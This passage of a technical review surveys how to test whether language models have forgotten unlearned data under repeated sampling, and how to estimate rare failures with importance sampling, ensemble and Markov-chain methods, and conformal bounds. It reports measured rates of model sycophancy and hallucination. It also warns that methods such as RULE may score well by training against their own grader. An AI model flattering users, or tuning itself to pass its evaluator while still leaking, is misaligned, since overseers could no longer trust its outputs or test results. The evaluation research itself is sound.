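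They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, and none came close to this target. NPO and DPO, a related method that trains the model to prefer other answers, often levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the retrained model as unlearning went on. For the question about the father's profession, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated a single word, while the DPO model sometimes output a statement that it didn't cover the subject. A model that had never been trained on text about the author would name a profession. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image models, where four methods for forgetting a painter's style all increased FADE.

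These results show that the unlearned models don't behave like retrained ones. But a model that produces only gibberish leaks nothing and still has a very high FADE, so a high FADE is not evidence of leakage.

FADE can also be low when a model occasionally leaks a secret. Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained one except that it reveals a secret in 1% of its answers, and the retrained model would produce that secret once in a billion. This adds only about 0.16 to FADE. For the father's profession, the published probabilities of ten guesses imply that the first term alone is at least 0.6 between copies A and B, neither of which ever saw the answer. The leak would be indistinguishable from the variation between seeds, and 100 samples might not contain it. For a password, counting leaks and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound works much better.

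### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning replaces tests of a finished model with a guarantee about the algorithm that produced it. Training involves random choices, so retraining could result in many different models. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the standard definition. An unlearning algorithm is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in T] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in T] + \delta$$

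and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

For example, let $T$ contain every model that leaks a certain password in more than 1% of its answers, and suppose retraining would produce such a model once in a million runs. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, unlearning would produce one at most about 13 times in a million runs. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows, because $e^{\epsilon}$ grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 at $\epsilon = 10$.

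The guarantee also covers every later use of the weights, because anything computed from a protected output keeps the same protection. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) describes this property, which is called immunity to post-processing. The guarantee holds for any prompt, any decoding settings and any number of samples, even after further training on other data, whereas a bound from samples covers one prompt under one group of settings. But a certificate allows the unlearned model to guess as well as a retrained one, so a certified model could still score around 0.622 on TOFU.

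A common way to get a certificate is to prove that the unlearned weights lie within some distance $\Delta$ of the retrained weights, and then to hide the remaining difference with random noise. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) adds noise to each weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With the values above, $\sigma$ is about $4.8\Delta$. In a model with 8 billion weights, the noise would move the model about 430,000 times as far as $\Delta$, the distance it has to hide. This would be harmless only if $\Delta$ were tiny, and nobody knows how to prove that for a language model. Such proofs usually need a bowl-shaped loss function, with a single lowest point that retraining is sure to approach, and a language model's loss doesn't have that shape.

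The order of training is another obstacle. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. The results diverged within a few steps, and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by more than 20 percentage points. Unlearning was generally slowest when the model had learned that dataset last. They also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, gradient ascent makes models trained in different orders diverge exponentially. An algorithm that uses only the data to be forgotten and ignores the training history therefore can't match a model retrained without that data in every case.

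There has been progress under stronger assumptions. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss and instead limits the size of the weights or updates before adding noise. Al Mahmud and colleagues train a base model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result, and keep that model permanently. To handle a deletion request, they return to the base model and fine-tune it on the retained data, which takes about half as much computation as retraining. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that a deployed model trained without differential privacy can't gain its guarantees later, and that the noise makes models less useful. Sampling is still the practical option for most models already in use.

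### Erased or only suppressed

Sampled answers show how a model behaves with its current weights, but not whether unlearning erased the knowledge or only made the model unlikely to express it, because both can produce the same output distribution. The difference matters if someone trains the model further, since that may bring back knowledge that was only suppressed.

Recent experiments suggest that unlearning often only suppresses information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that unrelated training can bring erased concepts back, and moves the relevant weights back along almost exactly the path unlearning took. These results would be hard to explain if unlearning had destroyed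 the information.

Suppression can turn into erasure if training continues long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned networks on an artificial language from which they had deleted some grammatical rules. The networks soon stopped using these rules, but for some time they could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network could. With much longer fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared. The networks could have passed an output-only test of forgetting at the first stage, long before the knowledge was gone.

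A developer who keeps the weights private can bound the leakage of the model that users query, and suppression may be good enough. Once the weights are public, each fine-tuned copy is a new model with its own leakage probability, and the original model's bound doesn't apply to it.

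## Training models so that their samples do not leak

Standard unlearning methods train against one reference answer per question, but a model that samples can reveal the same fact in many other ways. Developers have to train on more of the output distribution to lower the probability of leakage. Researchers have tried two approaches, making the model's answers less varied and training the model on its own samples.

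### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so making the reference answer less likely makes other answers more likely. Suppose a model gives the reference answer 60% of the time, a paraphrase of it 30% of the time and something harmless 10% of the time. If training removed the reference answer and kept the ratio between the other two the same, the paraphrase would rise to 75%, so the leakage probability would fall only from 90% to 75%.

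Gradient ascent can even make some leaking answers more likely. At each position in the answer, a training step lowers the reference token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest alternative gains most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this the squeezing effect. They collected alternative answers to TOFU questions from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. The likeliest alternatives were also the closest in meaning to the reference answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these alternatives more likely. Gradient ascent later ruined the model's ability to write, which ended the effect, but under NPO they stayed likely. Asked which language a fictional author writes in, the NPO model named the right one in different words from the reference answer,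 and its response had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.20.

NPO also lowers the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. A model can therefore reduce the loss by making only the answer's opening words less likely, and the secret may remain as likely as before after a different opening. Once the first sensitive token is sampled, the rest tend to follow with high probability, as in the driving-test example from *Leak@k*. If the first token of a secret has a probability of 2% and each of the four remaining tokens has 90%, a single sample has a 1.3% chance of leaking the secret, and 128 samples have an 82% chance of leaking it at least once. Training has to make that first token very unlikely after every opening the model might use.

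### Entropy optimisation

In the paper that introduced their evaluation framework, Scholten and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce leaks under sampling. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. For a question $x$ with reference answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, they average the entropy over all positions:

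$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\big), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

They then add this average to an existing unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, such as NPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_\theta] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_\theta]$$

The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, so training reduces entropy on the forget set and the model gives nearly the same answer each time. The weight $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative, which rewards higher entropy on the retain set and keeps other answers from becoming repetitive.

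Adaptive temperature uses this difference. The decoder averages the probability of the most likely token over the positions in an answer. If this mean confidence exceeds 0.9, the decoder sets the temperature to 0, so the model answers greedily. Each question about the forget set should then get the same answer every time, while the model still samples its answers to other questions.

On TOFU, the spread of the ROUGE-L scores approached zero as $\lambda_f$ increased. Scholten and colleagues checked diversity on questions about real authors and world facts, which they had not used in training. With a sufficiently negative $\lambda_r$, the answers were more diverse than those of plain NPO. The entropy terms mostly had small effects on utility, TOFU's measure of general performance. Without them, utility was about 0.50 for all three sizes of forget set. With $\lambda_f = 1$ and $\lambda_r = 0$,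 it was 0.49 for two sizes and 0.47 for the third.

Reducing entropy makes the most likely token even more likely, whether or not it is safe. If the secret token has a probability of 60% and a safe one 40%, this pushes the secret towards 100%, and the model will leak it nearly every time. The unlearning loss must therefore first make a safe token the most likely.

Like a low top-p, the temperature rule is part of the decoder, not the model's weights, so it offers no protection once other people can download the model.

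### A conflicting result

*Leak@k* tested entropy optimisation under the name NPO+ENT and found slightly more leakage than with plain NPO. For a single answer, the average leakage score was 0.246 with NPO+ENT and 0.206 with NPO. For the most revealing of 128 answers, the averages were 0.764 and 0.745. Judging by the paper's repeated tests of one model, the gap at 128 answers is only about two standard deviations, but the gap for single answers is far too large to be sampling noise.

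The two papers' experiments differed in several ways:

| | Scholten and colleagues | *Leak@k* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Phi-1.5 | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Scorer | ROUGE-L | entailment model |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| NPO's $\beta$ | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Entropy term for the retain set | in some experiments | none in the stated loss |
| Adaptive temperature | threshold of 0.9 | none described |

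In *Leak@k*, NPO+ENT leaked on 25.2% of questions under greedy decoding, and NPO on 19.0%. Neither top-p nor adaptive temperature changes a greedy answer, so this gap must come from the training, the base model or the scorer.

The low learning rate is a plausible explanation. It was a tenth of both the rate Scholten and colleagues used and the rate *Leak@k* lists for plain NPO. Weak training would leave the model closer to its original state, and NPO+ENT's leakage falls between the original model's and NPO's at every $k$. Weak training would also explain why the answers stayed varied. Leakage tripled between 1 and 128 answers, but it would hardly have grown with $k$ if the entropy term had made each answer nearly certain.

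The missing temperature rule could account for the leakage at high $k$. If the rule had applied to every forget-set question, leak@k would have stayed at the greedy rate of 25.2%. That rate is worse than NPO's for one answer but better for two or more.

The choice of scorer also weakens the original claim. The greedy answers from Scholten and colleagues' model averaged a ROUGE-L score of 0.20, the same as the NPO answer that named the right language, so a score this low doesn't show that the answers left out the facts. A direct comparison would train both methods at the same learning rate and grade the same answers with both scorers, with and without the temperature rule.

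Some newer methods raise the entropy on the forget set instead. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) aims to spread the probability evenly over the K tokens that are most likely under a frozen copy of the model. If K were 10, a secret token among them would still have a 10% probability, and 128 samples would almost certainly reveal it. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy at each position only until it reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. If that fraction were one half, the entropy loss would be zero even when the secret token had a probability of 50%, as long as the remaining probability was spread evenly over the vocabulary. Whether a method raises or lowers entropy, entropy is a poor substitute for sampling answers and checking them.

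### Partial model collapse

Models that train repeatedly on their own outputs tend to lose variety until they give only a few answers, which researchers call model collapse. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause this deliberately, but only for questions in the forget set. Their method, partial model collapse or PMC, repeats these steps:

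1. Compute the ordinary training loss on a batch of retain-set answers.
2. Sample $n$ answers to each forget-set question in the batch from the current model.
3. Score each answer as 1 minus its ROUGE-L overlap with the greedy answer the model gave before unlearning.
4. Pick the highest-scoring answer and compute the loss for training the model to give it.
5. Update the model on both losses, then draw new samples.

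Picking the best of $n$ answers speeds up the change. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers has no overlap with the old one, and the model learns to reproduce the picked answers exactly. After one round, the share is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n$ = 10, a share of 0.1% grows to 1%, then 10%, then 63%. Real training is less exact. Phi-1.5 needed at least 10 samples per question to reach answers with no overlap with the old answer, and training with fewer ended in answers that still shared words with it.

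PMC doesn't need the true answers, which helps if the developer no longer has the data. But a model that has learned the forget set will usually give the true answer. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B's greedy answers had a ROUGE-L score of 0.95 against the true ones. The true answers therefore still affect which samples PMC picks, although the method never trains directly against them.

The score rewards any text that differs from the old answer. After training, the models gave invented facts, gibberish or generic refusals, and Llama-3.2-3B typically gave empty answers. Utility dropped when the answers collapsed, but it recovered quickly.

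In their own test, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95. For almost every question, none of the answers overlapped with the true one. The result held when they forced each answer to begin with "The answer is:". The same opening made a model trained to say "I don't know" leak heavily. PMC also avoided a side effect of NPO, which made some correct answers so unlikely that an attacker could often find them by picking the least likely of four options.

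*Leak@k* tested PMC on a smaller Llama model, with temperature and top-p set to 1.0 and the entailment scorer, and found more leakage. Average leakage was 0.010 for one answer and 0.149 for the most revealing of 128. The retain score fell from 0.369 to 0.235, so some of the reduction in leakage may reflect general damage to the model. In the PMC paper, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost only about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

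### RULE

*Leak@k* proposes its own method, RULE, which searches for leaks and trains against the ones it finds. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. Unlearn the model with a standard method, such as GradDiff.
2. Sample 20 answers to each forget-set question and 5 to each retain-set question.
3. Score them with the entailment model and keep those that match the true answer.
4. Add the matching answers to the forget set and the retain set respectively.
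5. Train on the enlarged sets for five epochs, and repeat from step 2 until there have been three rounds.

The whole process took about two hours, compared with 10 minutes for the initial unlearning. *Leak@k* reports these average scores on TOFU:

| Method | One answer | Most revealing of 128 | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
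| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

RULE can train only against leaks that it samples. A leak that occurs in 1% of answers has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of twenty, and a 45% chance of appearing over three such rounds if its probability doesn't change between rounds. RULE can remove the leaks it doesn't sample only if training on common leaks also makes rare ones less likely.

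Li and colleagues also add sampled answers to the forget set, but their method, BS-S, doesn't filter them, so it trains against harmless answers as well as leaks. Filtering avoids this but makes the result depend on the scorer.

RULE performed much worse on MUSE-News. Because the benchmark's forget set consists of articles, the researchers had GPT-4o write training questions about them and checked that none overlapped with the test questions. They started from a BLUR-NPO model, sampled 50 answers per question and treated a ROUGE-L score of 0.5 or more as a match. RULE lowered the score for the most revealing of 128 answers from 0.79 to 0.68, but raised the single-answer score from 0.12 to 0.15. The retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. With 100 test questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% margin of 0.21 for the difference between two averages, which is too wide to confirm even the improvement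 at 128 answers.

### Training against the metric

On TOFU, RULE selects its training examples with the same entailment model that later scores it, so the scorer's sensitivity could drop sharply, as described earlier for judges.

For example, the entailment model flags 26.1% of GradDiff's answers as leaking. If it catches 95% of leaking answers and raises no false alarms, another 1.4% of answers leak undetected. Suppose RULE removes every detectable leak and leaves the rest. The measured leakage would be zero, but if the missed leaks were spread evenly over the questions, 128 attempts at each would still reveal the answer to 83% of them. Nobody has shown that this happened, and training against detected leaks probably suppresses some undetected ones too, but the published score of 0.041 doesn't rule it out.

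The same problem affects the retain score, because RULE trains on retain-set answers that the entailment model has approved. This may be why RULE's score of 0.397 is higher than the original model's 0.369. Grading with the entailment model also gives RULE an advantage over PMC, which trained on ROUGE-L. PMC had the advantage in its own sampling test, where answers were graded with ROUGE-L.

Progress on one measure may not carry over to another. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained small decoders to read forgotten answers from a model's internal layers. They then developed PARS, an unlearning method that makes such decoders fail. Yet on TOFU, PARS still scored 73.7% for the most revealing of 64 sampled answers, only slightly better than NPO at 75.9%. (The paper's introduction says that PARS reduces this kind of leakage by 82.7%, which doesn't match its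 results table.)

A fair test of RULE or PMC would grade the answers with a different kind of scorer from the one used in training. People would also read a sample of the answers that the test scorer did not flag, since two automatic scorers can miss the same paraphrase.

The test would include new questions about the same facts, such as rewordings and questions that approach a fact from another direction. RULE was scored on TOFU with the same 400 questions it trained on, but on MUSE-News with new ones. This may partly explain why its TOFU result is so much better, although the models, scorers and facts also differ.

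The test should also include decoding settings that were not used for sampling in training. For a model whose weights will be public, it should cover a top-p of 1.0, several temperatures and forced openings, with any adaptive temperature rule switched off.

A high-probability bound also needs fresh samples drawn after training. The bound on the flagged rate is then valid even if training used the same scorer, but a bound on actual leaks requires measuring the scorer's sensitivity again.

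## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Direct sampling takes millions of answers without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. It also measures rare failures poorly. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 10,000 will contain no failures about 90% of the time. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

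### Reweighting another model's answers

Let $\pi$ be the output distribution of the target model, the one under test, and $q$ that of the second model. The failure probability is the sum of $\pi(y)h(y)$ over all answers, where $h$ is the yes-or-no scorer. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(y)$ changes nothing:

$$p = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\big[w(Y)\,h(Y)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

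The last expression is an average over the second model's answers, with each failure weighted by $w$. The identity holds as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure the target can produce. The evaluator draws $n$ answers from $q$ and averages $w(Y_i)h(Y_i)$.

Suppose the target can leak a secret in plain words or in a paraphrase:

| Answer | Target | Second model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
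| refusal | 0.9989 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| secret in plain words | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| secret in a paraphrase | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

In 1,000 answers, the second model gives on average 300 plain leaks and 200 paraphrased ones. With these counts, the estimate is (300 × 0.001 + 200 × 0.004)/1,000 = 0.0011, which is the target's true failure probability. In a single run, the estimate is typically off by about 4%. If we sampled 1,000 answers from the target itself, we would see no failures a third of the time. We would need about 480,000 answers from the target to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

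An answer's weight is the product, over all its tokens, of the target's probability for the token divided by the second model's. The evaluator therefore needs token probabilities from both models, which rules out many commercial systems. The target's probabilities must also reflect its decoding settings. If the target runs at a top-p of 0.9, any answer containing a token that top-p removes has a weight of zero.

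The ideal second model would produce only the target's failures, in the same proportions as the target does. Every answer would then have weight $p$, so one sample would be enough to find $p$. Nobody can build this model directly, because its probabilities are $\pi(y)h(y)/p$, which depend on the unknown $p$.

### Choosing the second model

Angell and colleagues start from modified copies of the target that fail more often. Stronger modifications produce more failures, but these are less like the target's own, so a few answers can get very large weights and make the estimate noisy.

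Two adjustments keep the second model close to the target. One mixes the models' probabilities at every token, with a share $a$ from the target and $1-a$ from the modified copy. The other uses the modified copy only for the opening tokens and the target for the rest of the answer. After the switch, both models assign the same probabilities, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight.

To choose the strength of the modification, the share $a$ and the switching point, Angell and colleagues draw a pilot sample of $k$ answers using many random settings. They then pick the settings that maximise

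$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,h(y_i)\,\log q(y_i)$$

Here $w$ corrects for how they drew the pilot sample. This is the cross-entropy criterion, which favours a second model that gives high probability to the failures the target is likely to produce. They used 10% of the requests for the pilot, then used a single second model for the whole dataset.

The logarithm in the criterion heavily penalises a model that rarely produces a common kind of failure. For example, a lopsided model might leak in plain words half the time and in a paraphrase only once in 100,000 answers. It scores clearly worse than the balanced model in the table if the pilot sample contains both kinds of leak, but better if the sample happens to contain only plain leaks.

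### How closely the estimates agree with direct sampling

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their comparison of greedy and sampled answers. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the second model and compared the estimates with the failure rates in 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates agreed closely. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time.

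The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures because their reference values are unreliable. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average. The comparison leaves out requests with no failures in the direct samples, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. It also replaces estimates of zero with one in a million. A small direct test that finds no failures is therefore counted as at least 100 times too low, and the measured advantage of importance sampling depends partly on the choice of one in a million.

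The researchers also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered or agreed with the user too readily (sycophancy) and how often they presented invented facts (hallucination). They used 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the behaviour, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

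Judge errors can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the toy example, a refusal has a weight of 2.0. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 answers, that error adds 0.002 to the estimate, almost twice the true failure probability.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results for the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. It compared that method with its own on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The probability of a toxic continuation of one prompt was about 1.2 in 100,000. Over 40 runs with 14,336 answers each, importance sampling gave an average estimate of 1.7 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, but it would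 return zero in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for importance sampling. A typical importance sampling run was therefore more informative, but a few large overestimates made the results more variable overall.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with 1,024 answers. In two of the three categories they report in detail, the second model failed less often than the target, so these results show what happens when the second model is badly chosen.

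### Unbiased estimates that are usually too low

Importance-sampling estimates are unbiased, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Nazeri and colleagues point out that such methods lack theoretical guarantees of accuracy.

For the lopsided model, a plain leak has a weight of 0.0006 and a paraphrased one a weight of 80. In 99% of runs with 1,000 answers, no paraphrase appears and the estimate is about 0.0003, little more than a quarter of the true value. These runs agree to within a few per cent, so repeating the test would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. In the other 1% of runs, a paraphrase appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.08. The average over all runs is still the true value, 0.0011.

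Liu and colleagues observed this kind of error when they widened the definition of a failure. They tuned the second model to produce stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused those stories to estimate how often stories exceeded lower thresholds. For the original threshold, the estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. For three progressively lower thresholds, the estimates were 20%, 36% and 58% too low, because the second model rarely produced the milder failures.

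Very small estimates are especially suspect. Angell and colleagues list an estimate of five in a trillion for a request to Phi-4. The failures in the sample were extremely unlikely under Phi-4, but other failures that the second model didn't produce could be far more likely.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that in a fairly general setting the estimate needs roughly $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target's failures from the second model. This divergence is the average of $\log\big(w(y)/p\big)$ over the failures the target would produce. The formula gives 2.5 samples for the balanced model and about 2,900 for the lopsided one.

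The figure for the lopsided model is much too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate converges as failures become rarer exactly when $n$ becomes large compared with $w(y)/p$ for almost all of the target's failures. Paraphrases make up 73% of those failures, and their $w(y)/p$ is about 73,000, so the evaluator needs far more than 73,000 samples. Averaging the logarithms understates the number needed because the easily found plain leaks partly cancel the paraphrases. An evaluator can't check either condition from the sample alone, since both depend on failures that may be missing from it.

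### Bounding the weights

Hoeffding's inequality and similar bounds apply to a weighted average only if the weights have a known maximum. Mixing the models token by token gives one, but it is usually far too large. Each token has a probability of at least $a\,\pi(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$ under the mixture, so each ratio is at most $1/a$ and an answer of $T$ tokens satisfies

$$w(y) \le a^{-T}$$

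With $a = 0.5$ and 64 tokens, the maximum is about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Switching to the target after 10 tokens lowers it to 1,024, which is still too large for a useful bound at ordinary sample sizes.

The evaluator can instead mix whole answers, by choosing the target with probability $a$ and the modified copy $s$ otherwise, and letting the chosen model write the entire answer. The weight is then

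$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{a\,\pi(y) + (1-a)\,s(y)} \le \frac{1}{a}$$

With $a = 0.5$, no weight exceeds 2, however long the answer is. This limit holds only if the denominator includes the answer's probability under both models, not just the one that generated it.

The scores $w(Y)h(Y)$ now lie between 0 and $1/a$, so every bound for graded scores applies after rescaling. Hoeffding's margin is

$$\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

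For 1,024 answers, $a = 0.5$ and an alpha of 0.01, the margin is 9.5 percentage points. The betting method does much better, giving a 99% upper limit of about 1.0% on the failure probability when the balanced model is mixed with the target in this way. But 1,024 direct samples with one failure would give an upper limit of 0.65%.

A tighter inequality can't remove this disadvantage, because a limit that is valid without further assumptions must allow for failures that the modified copy never produces. Those failures can appear only in the target's own answers, which make up about half the sample. Even if the test finds no failures, the limit therefore can't fall below 0.90%, twice the limit from a direct test of the same size that finds none. The estimate is also noisier than one from the balanced model alone, and in this example it needs about 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same precision.

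A much lower limit requires an assumption about the failures the evaluator hasn't seen. If every possible failure had a weight of at most 0.004, as in the table, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 0.13% from 1,000 answers. In a real test, the evaluator can't confirm that assumption from the sample.

Lower limits are much easier to obtain because they don't need a maximum weight. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 times the true value, so one hundredth of the estimate is a valid 99% lower limit. Betting gives a much better limit, about 0.096% with 1,000 answers from the balanced model, if the gambler happens to choose the best constant bet. Direct sampling with one failure in 1,000 answers gives 0.001%. Importance sampling is therefore well suited to showing that a model fails at least a certain fraction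 of the time, but poorly suited to certifying an upper limit.

### Reallocating samples during generation

Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble sampling, does not use a second model. The target model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses at checkpoints to copy promising partial answers and drop some of the others. For example, suppose there are eight partial answers with a weight of 1/8 each, and seven have begun as refusals. The method might continue with four of the refusals at 7/32 each and four copies of the eighth answer at 1/32 each, so that each group keeps its total weight. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail at the end.

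The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the partial answers, but poor grouping makes it noisy. In the TinyStories test, grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, because it is hard to predict from a story's opening how toxic it will become. Two versions that grouped early text by the model's internal representations were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the standard deviation of the estimate from a single run was still about 1.6 times the true failure probability.

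Because every answer comes from the target, evaluators can reuse the weighted sample when they widen the definition of a failure. In the test where importance sampling gave estimates up to 58% too low, the three versions that used internal representations stayed within 3% of the reference values for the wider definitions. Like importance sampling, this method gives no high-probability upper bound for a single run.

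### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, look for rare answers by repeatedly rewriting one answer. They first choose a graded score $\phi$ and a bias $b$ that controls how strongly the search favours high scores. Each step then works as follows:

1. Cut the current answer at a random position.
2. Let the target write a new ending.
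3. Accept the new answer if its score is at least as high. Otherwise, accept it with probability $e^{b(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}$, and keep the old answer if the new one is rejected.

With a bias of 0.5, for instance, the chain accepts a drop of 4 in the score 14% of the time. For answers of a fixed length, a long enough chain visits each answer in proportion to $\pi(y)e^{b\phi(y)}$. The researchers run chains with several biases, pool the answers, and use weights based on the whole mixture to recover probabilities under the target. New endings come from the target, so its probabilities cancel out of the calculation. Evaluators don't need token probabilities, but they must be able to make the model continue from a given text.

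Dorman and colleagues applied this method to TinyStories-8M, with one prompt and answers of 100 tokens. One of their scores was a readability index, since text that only an adult could read is a failure for a model meant to write for children. They generated about 8 million answers with the chains and compared them with 4.2 million direct samples. Both approaches used about the same number of tokens, just over 400 million, because a chain rewrites only half an answer on average. The chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, and their confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower relative to the estimates.

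These intervals have no proven coverage. The researchers computed 96% intervals with the bootstrap, by resampling whole chains, so the intervals don't account for any kind of failure that every chain missed. They also discarded the first 10% of each chain and all samples from biases at which parallel chains disagreed too much. When they doubled the number of steps, some tail estimates changed by almost their own size, and they conclude only that such estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. The theory guarantees convergence as the chains grow longer, but doesn't guarantee accuracy after a given number of steps.

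Many of the texts the search found with the most extreme readability scores were long repetitions of a single syllable, a kind of failure nobody would have written a test for. The model gave these texts fairly high probability, and chains with a strong bias tended to get stuck in them.

A yes-or-no score for failure doesn't work well, because it gives the chain no gradual path towards a failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest a graded score instead, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe answers. Failures that contain none of those words would still be hard to find.

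### Predicting how many answers a prompt allows

Another approach bounds the number of answers a model gives before its first unsafe one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) write $T$ for the position of the first unsafe answer and seek a lower bound $\hat L$ for each prompt, such that $T \ge \hat L$ for 90% of new prompts. If answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability 0.001, the ideal bound is 106, because the chance that the first 105 answers are all safe is 90%.

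They train a model to predict this bound from the prompt and then correct it on separate calibration prompts, a technique known as conformal prediction. Since nobody can sample every calibration prompt until it fails, they decide at random, before sampling, which prompts to test. They test each chosen prompt up to a limit based on its predicted bound, and give it a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. With $m$ calibration prompts and a largest weight of $\gamma$, the share of new prompts with a correct bound is at least

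$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, as long as the prompts are independent draws from the same population as future prompts. It doesn't require a good predictor or independent answers to the same prompt.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic completions. They generated about 30 million answers and labelled them with an automatic classifier. They used 500 answers for each training prompt and varied the average calibration budget from 10 to 1,200 answers per prompt. In five repetitions, about 90% of the bounds were correct at every budget. The theorem guarantees 84.5% with about 19,900 calibration prompts, $\gamma = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

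The sampling budget also limits how high the bounds can go. In this experiment, no bound could exceed twice the average calibration budget, or 2,400 answers at most. For independent answers, a 90% chance of no failure before the 2,400th answer corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 23,000. Reaching one in a million would take a far larger budget, so the method still needs many samples to address rare failures. However, it spreads the sampling over many prompts, and a new prompt needs only a prediction, with no sampling.

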